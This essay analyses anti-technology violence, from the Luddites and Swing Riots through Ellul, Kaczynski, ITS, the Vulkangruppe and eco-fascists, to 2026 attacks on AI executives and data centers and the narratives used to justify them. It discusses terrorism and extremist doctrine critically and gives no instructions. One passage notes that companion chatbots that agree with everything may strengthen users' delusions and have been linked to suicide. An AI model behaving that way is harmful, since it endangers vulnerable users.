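Machine-breaking sometimes won concessions on pay, as at the Nottingham meeting of March 1811. But later agreements broke down because some employers ignored them, and the attacks resumed. Hobsbawm judged that before national trade unions existed, riot was at least as effective as any other way for weavers, sailors and miners to put pressure on employers. He added that this was a modest claim, since these workers were usually only trying to keep their wages from falling.

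Machine-breakers could also delay a technology locally. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of widespread use there until the late 1780s. After the Wiltshire attacks of 1802, all but the keenest innovators avoided the new finishing machines for several years. In 1816, petitioners from Trowbridge complained that the machines had been absent during the war but were now increasing in number every day.

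It is hard to know how much of the delay the rioters caused. Many small manufacturers also disliked the new machines, because the machines were expensive and helped larger rivals, and some were glad of an excuse not to buy them. The local delays did not stop industrialization. By the time the next slump arrived, factories had usually recruited new workers to run the machines, and the displaced hand workers had lost their leverage. Weavers in Lancashire broke about 1,000 power looms in three days in 1826, but power looms later replaced the weavers.

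### The Swing Riots

The best statistical evidence comes from a later and larger wave of unrest among farm workers. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. The rioters often warned a farmer to stop using his machine and broke it only if he refused. Some sent threatening letters signed "Swing". The unrest spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, although most were not hanged.

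Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether threshing machines caused the riots. They found machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 and through agricultural surveys, then compared the machines' locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

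That comparison alone can't show that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to test for cause. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Clay made no clear difference to unrest before 1830, but during the Swing Riots parishes with more clay had significantly fewer incidents, as we would expect if the machines helped cause the riots.

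The method depends on clay soil affecting the riots only through threshing machines, which is plausible but hard to prove. The poor harvest of 1830, for instance, might have hurt wheat-growing parishes in ways that would not show up in earlier years. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A simple comparison, adjusted for other differences between parishes, links each recorded machine to about 0.4 extra incidents, while the soil method gives more than six. Multiplying the larger figure by the average number of recorded machines would attribute more riots to them than took place. One likely reason is that the records are very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a published advertisement mentioning one. Each recorded machine may therefore represent several unrecorded ones.

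The riots probably had more than one cause. Many villages had used threshing machines for decades without collective opposition. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that accounts of both the Luddites and the Swing riots had "greatly exaggerated" the fear of being replaced by machines. Griffin partly blames the spread of the riots on a court that sentenced the first machine-breakers to only four days in jail. Workers elsewhere took this as vindication. But the death penalty hadn't stopped the knitters in 1812. The soil evidence makes it hard to dismiss the machines as a mere pretext, though it doesn't show how many riots they caused.

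Whether the riots kept the machines away afterwards is less certain. Hobsbawm thought the farm laborers of 1830 were the most successful machine-breakers, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale, although the laborers soon lost their wage increases. In a policy brief, Caprettini and Voth (2018) reported that farmers in riot areas later avoided several kinds of new machines, and that parishes farther from the unrest produced more patents. The brief has no figures for either effect, and the main text of their 2020 article omits both findings. The riots probably delayed the machines in the worst-affected areas, but it is not known for how long.

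### Did reform end the violence?

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, retold the Luddites' story in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) as a precedent for resistance to technology companies today. He and others conclude that violence over machines receded once governments regulated industry and supported the people it harmed.

The dates only loosely fit the idea that reform ended machine-breaking. Large-scale machine-breaking faded after 1830, and Parliament widened the vote in 1832 and passed a significant factory law in 1833. But most laborers still couldn't vote, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. The state had also just imprisoned or transported large numbers of rioters. Caprettini and Voth cite research suggesting that the Swing Riots helped bring about the 1832 reform, so some of the causation may have run the other way.

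The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people with alternatives were less likely to riot. The link between threshing machines and unrest was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, as in more remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, leaving laborers with nowhere to graze a cow, and weaker where poor relief was generous, according to the 2018 brief. Caprettini and Voth call the results on jobs and enclosure suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller groups of parishes. Voth went further when he told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. More support may be good policy, but the Swing data can't show how much would prevent violence today.

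### From neo-Luddites to AI

In the 1990s some critics of technology adopted the name "Luddite". The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer on a New York stage in 1995. Do or Die's *The Luddites War on Industry* (1997), a history by British radical environmentalists, ends with a section on the possible rebirth of Luddism. Many neo-Luddites objected to whole classes of technology, or to industrial society itself, which the knitters of Nottinghamshire had never done. The label also covers both peaceful critics and Kaczynski, who was mailing bombs in the same years, so it is a poor guide to whether someone approves of violence.

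Merchant's comparison with AI is strongest when applied to work. Like the croppers, many illustrators, translators and programmers spent years learning to do work that their employers can now get done more cheaply by machine. They can object to how a company uses AI, and to who profits from it, without objecting to computers.

The Luddites' lack of redress has a less complete parallel today. Opponents of AI can vote, join unions and go to court, and some have won bans on data centers. Those bans don't help a translator who has lost her clients, and the law may not entitle her to anything. But she can campaign for a law that would, without the risk of prison that organizers of illegal unions faced in the Luddites' time.

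The comparison is weakest for the recent attacks. A hosier in Nottingham owned or controlled the frames, lived nearby and could meet the knitters' demands by paying the old rate. A city councilor can vote against a data center but has no say over how a company in another state develops AI. AI also has no equivalent of the wide frame, because a company can run the same model in many buildings at once. The aims differ even more, since no wage agreement could resolve a fear of human extinction like the one alleged in the Altman case.

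Popular support also differs. Whole villages kept the knitters' secrets, and farmers in Wiltshire left threshing machines outside for the rioters to break. Widespread dislike of AI is not evidence that the recent attackers' neighbors would protect them.

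## How did a doctrine of destroying industrial society develop?

The framework knitters of Nottingham broke machines to put pressure on hosiers, who could end the attacks by paying the old rate. Someone who wants to end industrial society has nobody to bargain with. To move from the knitters' position to this one, a person has to believe that technology forms a single system that no owner or government controls. The most influential version of that belief came from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian who rejected violence.

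### Ellul's theory of technique

Ellul published his main book on the subject in 1954, and it appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every method, in any field, that people have worked out rationally for efficiency. The term covers filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as power looms.

Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous, developing by its own logic regardless of what people want or think is right. This can happen without machines having wills of their own. Suppose one hospital finds a faster way to schedule operations. Other hospitals copy it to keep their funding. Suppliers and medical schools then adjust, which creates problems that call for more techniques. Nobody chose the result, even though each decision along the way was sensible. Ellul also thought that techniques depend on one another so closely that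 changing one disturbs many others.

According to Sociopedia's *Ellul, Jacques*, Ellul believed that elections and revolutions rarely change much, because whoever wins goes on governing by the same technical principles. Extremists describe a similar sense that political channels are closed, but Ellul drew a peaceful conclusion from it. He recommended small communities based on cooperation and mutual aid, and he thought real change had to be moral and social. His position is at least consistent, because he saw the problem as a way of thinking, which violence can't destroy.

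### Kaczynski's argument

Theodore Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley until 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. His 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, turned Ellul's theory into a case for revolution. He added details in a 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*.

Kaczynski thought people need goals that take effort and need to reach them reasonably often. He called this the power process. Hunter-gatherers met this need by finding food and shelter. Industrial society makes survival easy for most people in rich countries, but puts the remaining dangers, such as a nuclear accident or an economic crisis, beyond any individual's control. People then turn to "surrogate activities", such as sport, scientific research or getting richer than they need to be, which he believed never fully satisfy anyone. He also believed modern life requires "oversocialization", in which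 people absorb social rules so deeply that they feel constrained and powerless. He blamed these conditions for much of the depression and anxiety in modern societies.

He then argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest. The car was optional at first, but cities spread out around it until walking became impractical and even reluctant people had to drive. Each new technology seems worth having when it arrives. Few people would refuse a genetic treatment for a hereditary disease, but Kaczynski thought a long series of such treatments would turn human beings into engineered products.

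In his view, reform fails for two reasons. Societies are too complex to predict their own development, so they can't steer it. Societies also compete with one another, so a country that gives up fossil fuels leaves more for its rivals, who then grow stronger. The same applies to any group that restrains its use of technology.

Kaczynski saw only two possible outcomes if the industrial system kept developing. Intelligent machines might wipe people out, or people might survive like domestic animals, comfortable but without freedom. He concluded that a small, committed group should use crises to bring the system down, even though many people would die in the collapse. He told followers to ignore all other causes, including social justice, as distractions.

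UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) reports on the first extensive study of where these ideas came from, by the political theorist Sean Fleming. Fleming traced them to Ellul and two other well-known academics, Desmond Morris and Martin Seligman. Morris, a British zoologist, wrote about how animals and people behave once survival takes little effort. Seligman, an American psychologist, is known for research on learned helplessness, in which animals or people who repeatedly fail to control what happens to them stop trying. The power process combines ideas from Morris and Seligman, and the idea of an indivisible system comes from Ellul. Kaczynski built a doctrine of violent revolution largely from respectable books whose authors didn't call for one. The Society Pages, a sociology site, accuses him of egregiously misusing Ellul.

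### The bombing campaign

Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were the owner of a computer store, an advertising executive and the head of a timber-industry association. In 1995 he offered to stop the bombings if a major newspaper published his essay. The Washington Post printed it that September, and The New York Times shared the cost. Kaczynski's brother recognized the ideas and style. Police arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received life sentences without parole, and died by suicide in 2023.

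Kaczynski's lawyers blamed mental illness, and a psychiatrist for the defense provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. Prosecutors said he was sane, killed out of hatred and used politics as a cover. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, checked both accounts against the journals, drafts and letters now held in university archives. He found little evidence of delusions. The prosecutors had a 1971 journal entry in which Kaczynski called his motive personal revenge, but in the same entry he wrote that he wanted revenge on the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming concludes that psychology may help explain why Kaczynski became violent, while his ideology explains why he attacked scientists and executives rather than people he had quarreled with.

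In that entry Kaczynski also wrote that he didn't expect to achieve anything, which fits badly with the later picture of him as a strategist. His theory doesn't explain how killing a computer store owner would weaken a system that, by his own account, no individual controls. The bombs got his essay published, but the revolution he hoped for never came. Al-Gharbi (2023) writes that few people read the whole essay and that few wanted a revolution in the prosperous late 1990s.

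People still argue about whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist. In *20 Years Later*, Barnett reads the essay as an attempt to inspire like-minded environmental extremists. Fleming's archival evidence suggests otherwise. Kaczynski sincerely valued wild nature, an idea he took partly from the environmental historian Roderick Nash, but he valued it mainly because people could live there without supervision. He hadn't heard of the radical environmental group Earth First! until about 1987, nine years into his campaign. He then wrote advice for its members, hoping to turn them from protecting wilderness to fighting technology.

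The origins of Kaczynski's doctrine matter to people who had no connection to him. When his essay appeared, conservative commentators compared it to a book by Vice President Al Gore. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's face on billboards in Chicago with a caption that associated him with people who believe in global warming.

### Where the argument fails

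The philosopher Ole Martin Moen gives the most careful reply to Kaczynski in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). He accepts that technology has done real harm and that competition makes it hard to control. His main objection is that Kaczynski counts only the harms. Life expectancy at birth has more than doubled worldwide since the late 18th century, thanks in part to vaccines, antibiotics and sewers, and Kaczynski gives this almost no weight in his essay.

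Moen thinks the omission comes from a hidden moral assumption. Kaczynski admits that hunter-gatherers were powerless against disease but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault, yet he doesn't allow that a modern office worker could be stoic about bureaucracy. He also concedes that people may legally leave society and live in the woods, as he did himself, but dismisses that freedom because society grants it. By these standards technology can never do any good, so his premises already contain his conclusion.

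The predictions have a similar problem, because Kaczynski says that no society can foresee its own development but is certain that industrial society must end in extinction or subjection. His argument about competition also counts against his plan, since countries that kept their factories would dominate those that had destroyed theirs. The revolution would therefore have to succeed almost everywhere at once, which is much harder to arrange than the reforms he calls impossible.

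The claim that technology is indivisible also looks weak. Governments have phased out leaded gasoline and most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industrial society carried on without them. Companies only replaced one technology with another, as Kaczynski could object, but this still means people can remove a harmful part of the system without destroying the whole. These cases don't show that governments will manage the same with AI, which is more useful than leaded gasoline and harder to replace.

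Others have shared some or even most of Kaczynski's worries without accepting his violence. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning about future machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned that an AI arms race could end in human extinction, and Moen notes that Bostrom's remedies are research, stronger institutions and international cooperation. The movement Anti-Tech Revolution, which shares its name with Kaczynski's 2016 book, drew on his writing but wants to dismantle the technological system by lawful means.

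### Other attacks on technology

Most of the groups that attacked technology during and after Kaczynski's campaign did not get their reasons from him. The French group CLODO attacked computer companies around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983, long before his essay appeared. Its attacks damaged offices and equipment but killed nobody. CLODO objected to the state and employers using computers to keep files on people and control them. In an interview, people speaking for the group said they worked with computers themselves and imagined other uses for them. Police never publicly identified the members.

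The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), active mainly in the United States from the 1990s, burned property to defend wild nature from industry. Its best-known attack caused $12 million in damage at a Colorado ski resort in 1998. HSToday attributes 189 acts of vandalism and arson to the ELF and the closely related Animal Liberation Front, with no deaths. The ELF's rule against harming living things reflected the belief, held by many radical environmentalists, that all life is sacred. Kaczynski, by contrast, saw nature as a violent struggle for survival, which made it easier for him to justify killing.

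The wider record supports this contrast. The researcher Michael Loadenthal collected 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal-rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Fleming points out that only four were fatal. Kaczynski committed three, and the fourth was the 2002 murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal-rights activist who said he was protecting Muslims. Federal prosecutions from 2004 onward broke up much of the ELF.

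Fleming cites research finding that radical animal-rights groups were more than five times as likely as environmental extremists to target people. In 2008, someone firebombed the home of a neurobiologist in Santa Cruz, California, while his family was inside. He used mice in his research, and the FBI suspected animal-rights extremists. Such attacks resemble the firebombing of Altman's home in that they target a prominent person's house, but the motive is different. These militants object to what researchers do to animals, and would presumably support replacing the mice with a computer model.

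#### Individualists Tending Toward the Wild

The group closest to Kaczynski, Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, or Individualists Tending Toward the Wild), appeared in Mexico in 2011 and began sending bombs to scientists that April. In August, a bomb exploded at the Monterrey Institute for Technology and Higher Education and injured two scientists. One had light burns and the other a perforated lung, according to Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025). ITS took its early arguments and its use of mail bombs from Kaczynski, and it singled out nanotechnology researchers.

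ITS later abandoned Kaczynski's goal of a revolution that would let the survivors live freely. It rejected any hope of winning and described its attacks as revenge on behalf of wild nature. It regarded ordinary citizens as part of the enemy and welcomed Covid-19 for the harm it did to civilization. Kaczynski repudiated the group in 2012.

By Lubrano's count, ITS claimed 48 attacks, including a parcel bomb sent in 2017 to the home of the chairman of Codelco, Chile's state copper company. Lubrano also attributes the 2011 killing of a Mexican scientist to ITS. But HSToday notes that ITS has falsely claimed murders in the United States, so its claims are poor evidence of what it did. The group's activity has declined in recent years.

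#### The Adinolfi shooting and the Vulkangruppe

In May 2012 gunmen shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the Italian nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg outside his home in Genoa. A cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation, a loose network of insurrectionary anarchists, claimed the attack. It blamed Adinolfi for the dangers of nuclear power and scientists for serving the state and industry. An Italian court later convicted two men. European anarchists who attack technology seldom try to hurt people, but the shooting shows that some of them considered an executive a legitimate target 14 years before the attack on Altman's home.

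The German Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, has attacked only infrastructure, with at least 13 attacks since 2011 on targets such as railways and power lines. In March 2024 it cut the power to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, and stopped production for several days. Tesla put the cost at several hundred million euros. The group accused Tesla of exploiting workers, damaging the environment and building cars that spy on people. A year later, a call to attack the company circulated on anarchist blogs, and arsonists struck dealerships in several European cities.

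Those arsons took place during large lawful protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government. The protesters and the arsonists had the same target, but most protesters wanted Musk out of government, a much more limited aim than ending industrial society. Even the Vulkangruppe's stated complaints are mostly about who profits from technology and who is harmed by it.

#### Eco-fascism

Eco-fascism has older roots than any of these groups. In 1815 the German writer Ernst Moritz Arndt linked the care of forests to the supposed purity of the German people, and the Nazis later made "blood and soil" a slogan. Modern eco-fascists claim that immigration destroys the environment, and some blame technology for cutting white people off from their land.

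Eco-fascists have killed far more people than Kaczynski did. Gunmen who expressed eco-fascist ideas murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, 23 at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the same year, and 10 at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. Their victims were overwhelmingly Muslims, Latinos and Black Americans, with no particular connection to technology. Christ (2021) points out in *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber* that such attackers choose the same victims as other far-right terrorists and leave pipelines and dams alone. Their racism explains their choice of targets much better than any view of technology does.

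Some far-right attackers borrowed from Kaczynski. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied parts of Kaczynski's essay into his own manifesto. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) reports that the Buffalo attacker also quoted it. Kaczynski's contempt for the left helps explain his appeal to them, but he rejected their racism. He called eco-fascism an aberrant form of leftism in a 2020 essay, and he thought an anti-technology movement had to include every race.

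### Lubrano's scheme

In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano tries to explain what such different people have in common. He identifies three kinds of threat that people have felt from technology: a material threat to their work and income, as the croppers felt; an ontological threat to their sense of who they are and their ties with nature and each other; and an existential threat to humanity's survival. He places the violent current mainly among people who feel the existential threat and have given up on reform.

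He also finds four features that recur across the insurrectionary anarchist, eco-extremist and eco-fascist milieus, though their content varies a great deal. Members see technology as a "mega-machine", a single system that has absorbed human beings as parts. They want to protect something natural or human from it. They expect an apocalypse that will sweep away the present order, and they favor a leaderless struggle by individuals or small cells to hasten the system's collapse.

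| Milieu | View of the mega-machine | What members want to protect | The apocalypse they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchism | A means for elites to build a "prison-society" | Individual freedom and the autonomy of nature | A war over technology that has already begun |
| Eco-extremism | The enemy of wild nature | Wild nature, with no concern for civilized people | Civilization destroys itself |
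| Eco-fascism | A force that separates a race from its land | An imagined racial and national purity | A race war, then a return to an idealized past |

The scheme helps explain why anarchists and neo-Nazis, who otherwise detest each other, can both admire Kaczynski. He attacked technology as a whole, and each group can give its own account of what technology is destroying.

However, the milieus are less alike than their shared features suggest. Fleming suggests asking what would make someone accept technology. Green anarchists might accept it if it promoted equality, eco-fascists if their own nation controlled it, and radical environmentalists if it protected the wilderness. Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy it, because he thought even a well-managed technological society would leave people unfree. By this test, hostility to technology is a basic belief for Kaczynski and ITS,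 but for many of the others it depends on something they care about more.

The scheme also fits poorly with people who fear only AI, since they see an existential threat but no mega-machine. Lubrano acknowledges that the attackers in the Altman and Indianapolis cases had no ties to any particular ideology or network. If such cases become common, his three milieus will cover a smaller share of anti-technology violence.

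### Links to the people accused in 2026

The clearest alleged link to Kaczynski is in Italy. On April 3, 2026, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old man on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, the man was an anarcho-primitivist, someone who thought civilization itself oppressive and wanted a return to pre-industrial life. If the allegations are true, he borrowed from Kaczynski selectively, since Kaczynski told his followers to stay away from anarcho-primitivists, whom he criticized for caring about too many other causes.

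The cells that claimed the attacks in Meudon and Pisa and the sabotage in central France belong instead to the same insurrectionary anarchist tradition as the people who shot Adinolfi. Their complaints about war, surveillance and profit resemble those of the Vulkangruppe. Anarchist blogs let such cells copy one another's targets and arguments without meeting. Because so few suspects have been identified, outsiders can compare the cells' statements but can't tell who knew whom.

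The evidence linking Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, to Kaczynski is thin. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama seems to have been inspired by Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with the 2024 murder of Brian Thompson, a health-insurance executive. Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had reportedly talked on a podcast about "Luigi'ing" technology executives. Mangione had once given Kaczynski's essay four stars out of five on a book-review site, though he also wrote that Kaczynski was rightfully imprisoned. That review does very little to connect Kaczynski to Moreno-Gama, because the example Mangione allegedly set was killing an insurance executive, not destroying technology.

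Moreno-Gama's alleged fear of extinction overlaps with one of the two futures Kaczynski predicted. But Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society even if machines never killed anyone, while the published allegations against Moreno-Gama concern AI and the people who build and fund it. Nobody has produced evidence that he was in contact with ITS, the Vulkangruppe or any other group described here.

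The remaining American cases provide even less evidence of a doctrine. The three-word note in Indianapolis contains no theory of technology, and no motive has emerged for the Mesa explosion.

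## Which narratives about AI are used to justify violence?

Someone with no theory of technology can justify an attack on an AI company or a local councilor if they believe that certain people are doing something terrible and that nobody will make them stop.

Five narratives about AI can be used to justify violence. All five start from some facts, and most people who believe a version of them are peaceful. A claim that lawful channels are closed, combined with a named culprit, is usually what turns the complaint into a call for violence. Either part alone is common in peaceful politics. Campaigners criticize executives by name every day, and many people who think voting is pointless just don't vote.

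### A secret plot by elites

In some Facebook groups that oppose data centers, conspiracy theories have begun to drown out the complaints that residents want to publicize. Fortune (2026) found posts that called the data centers "military bases", "killing machines" and tools for "population control".

These posts are partly based on fact. US immigration authorities use AI surveillance tools and merged federal databases, and journalists have found that they also monitor permanent residents and citizens. Israel's military reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to mark about 37,000 Palestinians for killing, though the military denies that any kill list exists. AI companies also try to shape the law. OpenAI joined a lobbying campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine*.

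People disagree about how much data centers share the blame for what their customers do. Jacinta González, an organizer quoted in City Journal, argues that they store the surveillance data. City Journal, a conservative magazine hostile to the movement, replies that almost any industry or agency can use them. Both points can be true of the same data center, but there is no evidence that anyone builds data centers to kill or control the people who live nearby.

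Believers in the plot narrative interpret visible lobbying as secret control. They think a hidden group already runs the government, so they see public hearings as staged and lost votes as further proof of the plot. They can dismiss even a victory, such as the ban on data centers in Monterey Park, as a distraction, so no result could convince them that lawful channels are open.

In antisemitic versions, the hidden group is Jewish. In an interview with The Good Men Project, the attorney Irina Tsukerman lists the claim that Jewish elites control AI among modern versions of old myths, alongside "Jewish space lasers". One interview isn't evidence of how common the claim is, but the older allegations behind it still circulate. ISD collected posts from several platforms and extremist forums in February and March 2026 and found allegations of Jewish control of politics and the media, though it wasn't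 studying claims about AI.

Several prominent AI executives are Jewish, so people who spread the narrative that AI is a Jewish plot can begin with a true statement. They then falsely infer that these executives share a plan because they are Jewish, and they blame all Jews for it, including those who have nothing to do with AI.

Supporters of data centers have their own conspiracy theory. In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, claimed that Chinese state media and foreign billionaires were among those influencing the campaign against AI. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign, beyond some limited findings from OpenAI. The theory includes no call for violence, but officials can use it as an excuse to ignore residents who object, and those residents may then conclude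 that nobody will listen.

Most conspiracy theories never lead to an attack, and the kind of attack varies among those that do. Wischerath's *Emotions and Violence Legitimation in Conspiracy Narratives* associates theories about 5G phone masts mainly with arson and the harassment of workers.

### A lever for collapse

Militant accelerationists are interested in AI mostly because other things depend on it. Modern societies need electricity and computing, and in Lubrano's account, extremists who want to bring down the "mega-machine" see power grids, data centers and research centers as its foundations. The part they consider most important changes as technology develops, and AI is now a leading candidate.

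Insurrectionary anarchists have been making a related argument in print. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) examines the 13th issue of the magazine *325*, which devotes 76 pages to the mega-machine idea. Similar language appears in statements claiming responsibility for attacks on infrastructure. The magazine and the statements draw on the same tradition, so the similarity doesn't show that the attackers read the magazine.

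People disagree about how much disruption sabotage can cause, but nobody has shown that it would lead to the permanent collapse of industrial society. The Vulkangruppe's sabotage in January 2026 blacked out part of Berlin, but the city did not collapse. There is even less evidence that life would be better after a collapse, and many eco-extremists don't claim that it would be.

This narrative departs from the usual pattern by blaming the whole system, which an engineer or a power line can represent, instead of a named culprit. Its claim about closed channels is also more extreme. Someone who wants a collapse would reject even a law that makes AI safer or fairer, because it would help the system survive. Better regulation might satisfy many people who hold the other narratives, but not those who hold this one.

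The alleged plot against the mixed martial arts event at the White House has something in common with this way of thinking. Prosecutors say the plotters meant to "jump-start" a revolution by killing President Trump and other leading figures, according to The Washington Times (2026). Eight men face charges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*. The alleged targets included Elon Musk, but also the vice president, the prime minister of Israel and Republican lawmakers who support Israel. This suggests that Musk's politics mattered more than his AI company.

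### Dispossession by named billionaires

In the third narrative, a few technology billionaires are getting richer by taking away everyone else's work. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found that people who threatened data centers online often named chief executives and mentioned their wealth. They named Mark Zuckerberg and Musk most. One of the most common themes was that people should destroy data centers before losing their livelihoods to them.

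There is some evidence that people are losing work to AI. Researchers at Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. The result holds after adjusting for shocks to particular firms. Economists still disagree about AI's effect on overall employment. The narrative is wrong when it treats the loss as total or assumes that one executive's death would reverse it, since a successor would face the same investors and competitors.

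AI executives have made statements that support this narrative. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs in several professions within one to five years. Altman has said that some categories of job could be "totally, totally gone". The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage told an audience in Washington that such talk can create desperation when it makes AI sound inevitable (The National, 2026). This is an expert's judgment, and he didn't cite data for it there. But the talk could help someone argue that political channels are closed, because a campaign for a new labor law may look pointless if the people who build AI say that nothing can stop it.

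#### The killing of Brian Thompson

People who hold this narrative often cite the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. The killing had nothing to do with AI. A text attributed to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with the murder, blamed the health-insurance industry for harm on a huge scale. Admirers raised money for his defense and sold merchandise with his picture.

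About a week after the killing, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered it completely or somewhat acceptable. The poll asked about a past killing by someone else, so in the two-pyramids model it is evidence about opinion, not action.

The Thompson killing offers a simple narrative to anyone angry at a large organization. One executive stands for every decision the company has made, and the attacker is seen as avenging people whom institutions failed. Mangione reportedly inspired the man accused of attacking Altman's home. The man accused of burning the Kimberly-Clark warehouse in April 2026 allegedly compared his act to the Thompson killing. He complained about pay and didn't mention AI, so the narrative evidently appeals to people with different grievances.

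Online, people have used Mangione's example more as slang than as a plan for violence. The Soufan Center found that most uses of "luigi-ed" to mean "killed" didn't seem to be credible threats. After the attack on Altman's home, some people posted messages of support like those Mangione had received, but there were far fewer of them, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026).

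The model also fits AI less well than it fits insurance. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation knows which company refused. An illustrator who loses her clients may not know which company's AI they are using, and the clients chose to use it. People who make the comparison have to ignore those choices and blame one famous person for all of them. They then claim that this person has bought the government, so that only fear will have any effect. Companies do spend heavily on lobbying, but they also lose, as New York's moratorium shows.

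### Injury to a family or a town

The fourth narrative is that AI has harmed people the speaker knows. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after long exchanges with a companion chatbot. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, who linked chatbots to over 30 crises, such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

The conversations and the crises are documented, but how much the chatbots contributed is often contested. A chatbot that agrees with everything may strengthen a delusion, but people who are already unwell may also spend more time talking to chatbots. The claim that companies want their users to die is false. Courts and regulators can deal with a negligent company, but people who believe a company is killing its users deliberately may think violence is justified.

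People often justify violence as a defense of their family, so a relative might turn violent even if the person harmed would not. That possibility remains theoretical, since there is no indication that the boy's family sought redress outside the law, and nobody has attributed any of the attacks described above to harm caused by a chatbot.

The recorded threats more often stem from harm to towns. Some of the complaints are well founded. Data centers use up to 26% of the electricity in Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world. In Georgia, a family may have to sell its home to make way for a power line. The utility can force the sale through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. According to the Soufan Center, 70% to 80% of the line's power will go to data centers.

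The causes and the numbers are often less certain. The jar of brown water from Georgia, for example, can't show what made the water brown. People can also exaggerate a real price increase as they repeat it. The Soufan Center, citing Bloomberg, wrote in 2025 that consumer electricity rates near data centers had risen by 267% in five years. Bloomberg's figure was for wholesale prices, which are only part of a household's bill, and it was the largest increase, not a typical one. Data centers can raise a resident's bill, but a resident who expects hers to nearly quadruple has been misinformed.

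The Soufan Center thinks stories about undrinkable water and lost homes have the greatest potential to radicalize people. Its evidence is that these stories get more attention online than arguments about the grid do. But attention is a poor measure of radicalization. For example, many people shared the story of a Kentucky farming family that turned down $26 million for part of its land, and the obvious lesson of that story is that landowners can refuse to sell.

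In the violent version of the narrative, the project is a betrayal by someone the residents know. A councilor who weighed tax revenue against noise, wisely or not, is accused of selling out the town. People direct their anger at local politicians even when a foreign company owns the data center, as in Aragon, Spain. The Soufan Center infers that people are angriest with the institutions they expected to protect them.

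Claims that the channels for objecting are closed are easier to check in a town dispute than in any of the other narratives. Opponents in Indianapolis got a public hearing. Those in Salix lost by a single vote, which is painful but does not mean they had no channel. Five residents of Box Elder County, Utah, are suing over a project on which they say nobody properly consulted them. If they are right, consultation was partly closed to them, but they can still use the courts.

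### Extinction caused by a few companies

The last narrative is that a few companies are building something that will kill everyone. Its factual basis is that people inside those companies have said it might. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and made a public statement. *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (Merchant, 2026) summarizes his claim that almost everyone at the big AI companies believes their technology could kill every human, yet they are doing little to stop it. Coxon worked at one of the companies and didn't survey the others, so "almost everyone" is his impression.

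The size of the extinction risk from AI is contested. Some critics call warnings about it "doom marketing", meaning that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Claims that extinction is certain, or that a few deaths would prevent it, go well beyond what is known.

People with the other complaints can usually point to something that has already happened, such as a lost job or a higher bill, but this one depends entirely on a prediction. Its believers therefore need a different reason to think peaceful channels won't work, and the reason is usually lack of time. They may accept that regulation works in general but think it will arrive too late.

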